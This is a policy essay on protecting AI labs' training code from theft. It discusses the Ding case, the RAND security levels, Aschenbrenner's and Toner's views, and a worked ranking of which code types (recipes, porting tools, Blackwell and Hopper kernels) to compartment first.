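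The choice of documents is also limited evidence of what thieves want. Ding took material from the area he worked in, which may have been what he understood best rather than what was most valuable. He copied more than 1,000 files, but the trial concerned 105 documents. Prosecutors had good reason to choose the ones they could most easily prove were secret and valuable, and the rest may have covered other subjects.

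Fondo also argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep the material secret. He said more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, and some carried no confidentiality notice. The jury still convicted Ding, so Google kept its legal protection at trial despite the wide access, though that access left it dependent on the honesty of a very large number of people.

Other accusations against Chinese developers in 2026 concern models' outputs rather than training methods. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale. Distillation needs only a model's answers, which are equally useful on any make of chip, so hardware lock-in does not protect against it.

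Only detected thefts can reach a court, and Ding was fairly easy to notice. Google discovered the main copying in late December 2023, about 19 months after it began. By then, the company had learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. A spy working for an established laboratory would not need to seek investors, and the laboratory might already have the chips and engineers to use stolen code within weeks.

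## Choosing which codebases to protect first: expert frameworks and a worked ranking

Strong security slows research, so a laboratory can't protect every file against a foreign intelligence service. The RAND paper by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the most detailed public guide to the problem, describes how to protect an insight once a laboratory has decided it matters, but leaves that decision to the laboratory.

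### The RAND framework

The paper draws on 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely. Most came from security. The paper lists three specialists in human intelligence (spying through people) but only one in AI research, so the group probably knew more about how thieves get information than about which information is most valuable.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as any technique or know-how that materially improves an AI system, including the code that implements it. Their examples include model architectures and FlashAttention. The definition therefore covers both tuned kernels and portable recipes, but not model weights or raw datasets.

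Four properties affect how hard an insight is to secure: its size, how many people need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Two more affect its value to a thief: transferability, which includes how easily the insight moves between hardware architectures, and shelf life, which is how long it gives an advantage. According to the paper, there is no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. An overheard phone call could give away the idea behind the transformer, the design of most language models, while a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines. Few people could memorize a large set of kernels, so controls on copying files should protect kernels better than they protect a short recipe.

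The paper sorts attackers into five classes and gives a security level for each. It follows an imaginary researcher who works on training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the researcher gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | She reads the full recipe in a repository open to all staff |
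| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | The recipe's team sends her a summary |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | She gets a summary without the techniques, through a channel that logs transfers and flags unusual ones |
| 4 | A state-backed group of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a mark that identifies her |
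| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Staff hand over the summary on a storage device, and she never learns who works on the recipe |

The paper relies mainly on compartments, which are groups of insights that only certain people and systems can access. At level 2, the compartments depend on managers' judgement. At level 3, each has a codeword and software enforces the boundary. At level 4, each has its own encryption keys, and at level 5, the most sensitive ones have separate buildings and staff.

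Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to rank insights or to match controls to types of insight. They point out that one recipe can exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memories, and each form needs different protection. That is a good reason not to match controls to types, but a laboratory that can maintain only a few strong compartments still has to decide what goes in them. The paper suggests tighter boundaries for insights that are unusually transferable or will stay useful for unusually long. It also notes that a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with enough compute, which makes the rival's chips another consideration.

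### Aschenbrenner, Toner and the value of secrets

Aschenbrenner would protect algorithmic secrets first. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he estimated that stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a cluster at least ten times larger, while export controls raised Chinese laboratories' compute costs by perhaps a factor of three. He also assumed that algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year (half an order of magnitude). On these numbers, one year of leaked progress would cancel the effect of the controls, and keeping two years of progress secret would give American laboratories a tenfold advantage.

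Later evidence suggests a smaller advantage. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. Multiplied by the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, that is a 15-fold increase a year, or about 4.3-fold in six and a half months. Secret algorithms probably account for only part of this gap, since Chinese developers also have fewer chips. But Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because the secrets have already leaked, and American laboratories may be keeping better methods for models they haven't released.

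The hardware gap looks larger. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. At Aschenbrenner's rate, algorithms alone would take about 2.4 years to improve that much. Anthropic, in an essay on keeping America's lead in AI, calls access to chips the most important ingredient and describes export controls as very successful. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The 16-fold figure is a national total, and a Chinese developer that concentrates its chips on one training run may be much closer to its American competitors.

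Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts model weights first in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Someone who steals the weights gets the model's capabilities without the team, time and money needed to train it. Algorithmic secrets, by contrast, often amount to a few sentences that researchers carry in their heads from one company to another. Toner considers stolen chip designs of limited use to a thief without access to a leading-edge factory. The claim about hardware lock-in rests on the same reasoning, applied to stolen training code and access to Nvidia chips.

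The known thefts don't follow Toner's order of value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. But Toner describes an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading laboratories. Thefts of weights may have gone unnoticed, but laboratories evidently can't wait until their weights are safe before protecting anything else.

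### Four questions about each type of code

No published source ranks types of training code by these considerations. The ranking below is an inference from the evidence in earlier sections, and it depends on four questions:

1. Does the code work on chips the rival has, or will have while the code is still useful?
2. How long would porting take?
3. Is an equivalent public?
4. How long will the code stay useful?

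The answer to the last question depends partly on how soon the rival could find the same method itself. Toner warns against assuming that Chinese progress comes only from theft, because Chinese researchers are inventive. But a shortage of chips may slow their experiments, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also notes, so chip controls may keep a stolen method useful for longer.

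A rough calculation combines the four answers by multiplying the share of the rival's computing power that the code can improve, the improvement over the best public code, and the number of useful months left after porting. The result is in fleet-months, each equal to the work the rival's whole fleet does in a month.

This example uses the invented fleet from the section on economic theory, including its Blackwell chips. A stolen recipe that improves the whole fleet by 50% for 18 months, less one month to adapt it, would be worth 1 × 0.5 × 17 = 8.5 fleet-months. Hopper kernels that are 9% better than public ones, used on 34% of the fleet for 24 months, would be worth about 0.7 fleet-months. Blackwell kernels that are 20% better, used on 17% of the fleet for 24 months, would be worth about 0.8.

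The recipe is worth more than ten times as much as either set of kernels, so moderate errors in the assumptions wouldn't change its rank. The order of the two sets of kernels is much less certain. The Blackwell kernels would be worth 2.4 fleet-months if half the fleet's computing power came from Blackwell chips, but nothing if the rival had no Blackwell chips and couldn't port the kernels.

### The ranking

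The table assumes a Chinese developer with many Hopper and Ascend chips and some access to Blackwell. The porting times are guesses.

| Priority | Type of code | Does it work on the rival's chips? | Porting time | Public equivalent | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Portable recipes and data pipelines | Yes, on almost any | Days to weeks, mostly for settings and number formats | Often none for the newest methods | Months to years |
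| 2 | Tools that port code automatically | Yes, once someone adds information about the chip | Days to weeks | Early versions, weak on complex kernels | Perhaps a year, until public tools catch up |
| 3 | Libraries that support several chip makers | Partly; Ascend probably needs a new lower layer | Weeks to months | PyTorch and Triton do much of the same work | Years |
| 4 | Blackwell kernels | Yes, for developers with Blackwell access | None on Blackwell; weeks to a year for Ascend | Close for attention, less so for low-precision training | Several years |
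| 5 | Hopper kernels | Yes, widely | None on Hopper; weeks to a year for Ascend | Very good | Several years, on a shrinking number of chips |
| 6 | Code for chips the rival cannot obtain | No | Weeks to a year | Varies | Little use until the rival ports it or gets the chips |

Portable recipes rank first because limited access to chips and the work of porting code would do little to stop a thief from using them. Among these recipes, methods for improving a model after its main training may need the most protection, since chip controls hardly restrict methods that need few chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that such methods are often inexpensive to apply and could let a small team strengthen a public model without the resources for full training.

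Data pipelines are in the same row because cleaning and filtering text mostly runs on ordinary processors, and the choice of what to keep doesn't depend on the AI chip. The Mercor breach shows that a laboratory's suppliers may hold part of this material. A strong compartment inside the laboratory does little to protect instructions and examples if a contractor keeps a copy on a less secure system.

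The last row covers kernels for Google's TPUs, and for Nvidia's Rubin chips as long as no rival can get those chips. It doesn't cover chip specifications, like those Ding took from Google, because they are useful to someone who doesn't have the chips. A laboratory that works with a chipmaker on future products should protect the specifications separately from the kernels.

The order would be different for other rivals. An American competitor can buy every kind of Nvidia chip, so Blackwell and Rubin kernels would rank higher. For a Chinese developer that still trains only on Hopper, Hopper kernels would be worth more than Blackwell ones.

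### Why porting tools and shared libraries may matter more than a kernel

A stolen porting tool weakens hardware lock-in more broadly than a stolen kernel does, because it shortens the delay for every piece of code its new owner wants to move to different chips, while a kernel improves only one operation on one kind of chip.

Suppose the rival ports the Blackwell kernels from the calculation above to its Ascend chips, which provide 49% of the fleet's computing power, and recovers half of the 20% improvement. If porting takes 12 of the 24 months in which the kernels are useful, the port is worth about 0.6 fleet-months. A tool that cuts porting time to two months raises this to about 1.1, so the tool adds about 0.5 fleet-months. Over two such codebases, the tool adds more than the Blackwell kernels were worth on their original chips.

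The rival could use the tool without stealing any code, by porting FlashAttention-4 or anything else that American engineers publish. The tool matters even more for code that loses its value quickly, since a slow port can use up most of that code's useful life.

A library that supports several makers' chips has a similar effect, because a thief can keep its portable upper layers and write only the part that connects them to the new chip. Such a library probably also includes tests that compare results across chips. These tests could be as valuable as the code, since the worst bugs in Yu's Ascend port were silent.

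The case for protecting porting tools has two weak points. A tool built around a strong AI model may be worth little to someone who steals only the surrounding code and has to use a weaker model. The tool might also be easy to rebuild. In the experiment with AI-written Ascend kernels, experts needed less than a day to write the notes for each new type of operation. If a few engineers could reproduce a tool in a month, it belongs near the bottom of the list. It deserves its high position only if it does something public tools can't, such as port a complete attention kernel and keep most of its speed.

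A laboratory can test this by giving one small team the private tool and another a public alternative, then comparing their results with the same set of kernels on a chip that neither team knows. If the private tool saves only a few days, ordinary protection is enough.

### Objections to the ranking

One objection is that a thief can learn portable ideas from chip-specific code. For example, FlashAttention-4's scheduling rule also sped up attention on the older H200. Kernels can also reveal a secret model design, because engineers often write them for particular matrix sizes and numbers of experts. Kernels for unreleased models should therefore have the same protection as the model definition until release. For other kernels, a laboratory can reduce the problem by keeping design notes and test results elsewhere and giving people who only run the code a compiled copy. An expert can still learn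 a lot from compiled code, but it takes longer.

A more practical objection is that a ranking makes no difference if one repository holds everything and every engineer can read it, because a thief who takes over one account gets the recipes and the kernels together. The laboratory has to divide the repository first, and it can use the ranking to decide where. It should separate the recipes and data pipelines from the rest before it separates Hopper kernels from Blackwell kernels.

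That division would be manageable if few people needed the details. Aschenbrenner thinks that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets in 2024, although only dozens at a given laboratory needed the key implementation details of any one breakthrough. These are rough figures from someone who had left OpenAI, but if they are about right, laboratories could probably restrict access a great deal without stopping much work. People who need access to several compartments are harder to deal with, because much AI research combines ideas from different areas.

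AI assistants can undo the division of the repository. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a large codebase may show restricted material to an employee without permission to see it. Each assistant therefore needs the same access limits as the person using it. At level 4, the paper bars code assistants that run outside the laboratory's own systems, which could be a serious drawback for a laboratory whose engineers write most of their code with such tools. Dividing the repository also does not protect messages, which the attacker reached at OpenAI in 2023.

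The ranking also depends on estimates of which chips rivals have, and these can be wrong or late. DeepSeek released its first model with a Blackwell pattern in April 2026, and DePue published his analysis in November. A laboratory that had waited for this evidence before protecting its Blackwell kernels would have been at least seven months late. If a rival loses its rented chips, a laboratory may also go on spending money to protect code the rival can no longer use.

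Underprotecting code is a worse mistake than overprotecting it. A laboratory can relax unnecessary protection in a week, but it can't get a stolen copy back, and a thief can store Blackwell code until the chips arrive. Code should therefore go in the bottom row only if the rival is unlikely to get matching chips at any time during the code's useful life. Very few Nvidia kernels meet that condition for more than a year or two. The case for the bottom row is stronger for kernels written for a chip that its maker never sells and rents only to vetted customers.

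Finally, protecting everything equally may be more practical. Sorting code takes time, people make mistakes, and engineers may underrate their own work to avoid restrictions. This objection succeeds at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard levels 1 and 2 as good practice with little effect on daily work, so a laboratory should apply them to all private code, including Hopper kernels. Doing so also helps the laboratory show in court that it took reasonable measures to keep its trade secrets.

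At the higher levels, sorting code saves a large laboratory more work than it takes. Suppose level 4 slows the people under it by 10%, a figure Aschenbrenner uses as a hypothetical. A laboratory with 1,000 engineers would lose 100 engineer-years of work each year if it applied level 4 to everyone, but only 15 if it applied it just to the 150 who work on recipes and porting tools. Even with ten people working full time on sorting code and checking the boundaries, the total would be 25. In a laboratory with 50 engineers who all work on everything, sorting might not be worth the trouble.

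### What laboratories can decide and what governments know

A laboratory can answer most of the ranking's questions itself. It can compare its kernels with public ones, measure how long it takes to port code to another chip, and judge how long a method will stay ahead of what competitors publish. It also decides who can read each part of the code, what to publish, and which suppliers may hold copies.

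An AI developer can't reliably find out which chips its rivals have. Press reports and patterns in model weights help, but they arrive late. Government agencies and chip suppliers are better placed to know. Under the November export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects sellers of advanced chips to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in the same information. It told data-centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

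For the ranking, laboratories only need to know whether Chinese developers can use fewer than 10,000 Blackwell chips in total or more than 100,000, and whether the number is rising. They don't need details of individual smuggling cases. An agency could give a range like this to a few cleared employees without revealing its sources, and update it every few months. The range would still be partly a guess, because the government's information on smuggled chips is incomplete too.

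Channels for such exchanges already exist. Toner recommends expanding voluntary programmes at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, through which agencies and laboratories share information about threats. She also wants intelligence agencies to investigate how Chinese companies try to acquire American AI capabilities. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA publicly warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models. That warning was about models' outputs, and a similar one about chips would be more useful for deciding which kernels to protect.

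Laboratories should also inform export-control officials. If a laboratory reports that someone has copied its Blackwell code, the officials can look more closely at large Blackwell rentals and shipments. Laboratories should warn one another too. They already share some information about attacks, but Toner has heard that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing for fear of breaking competition law. She recommends that the Justice Department issue guidance on what they may share.

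Laboratories also need the government's help to vet staff. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes applicants who got remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, and concludes that ordinary background checks may not stop state-backed infiltrators. Toner suggests that state employment laws may discourage laboratories from intensively vetting and monitoring staff, and asks Congress to consider removing such barriers.

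Vetting that is too broad can do harm. Just Security argues that treating every foreign researcher as a risk would push talent abroad, and that China is the main alternative destination. If the list of highly protected code is short, the laboratory needs intensive checks only for the people who work on that code. Choosing whom to check by citizenship instead would work poorly, since an American employee can sell a recipe as easily as anyone else.

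Laboratories have to make some of these decisions years before the threat is clear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the isolated buildings required for level 5 can take years to complete, and that staff clearances and separate suppliers also take a long time to arrange. Nobody can predict which Nvidia chips Chinese developers will be using by then. A laboratory that starts this work now should plan it around its portable recipes, which will be worth stealing whatever chips its rivals have.
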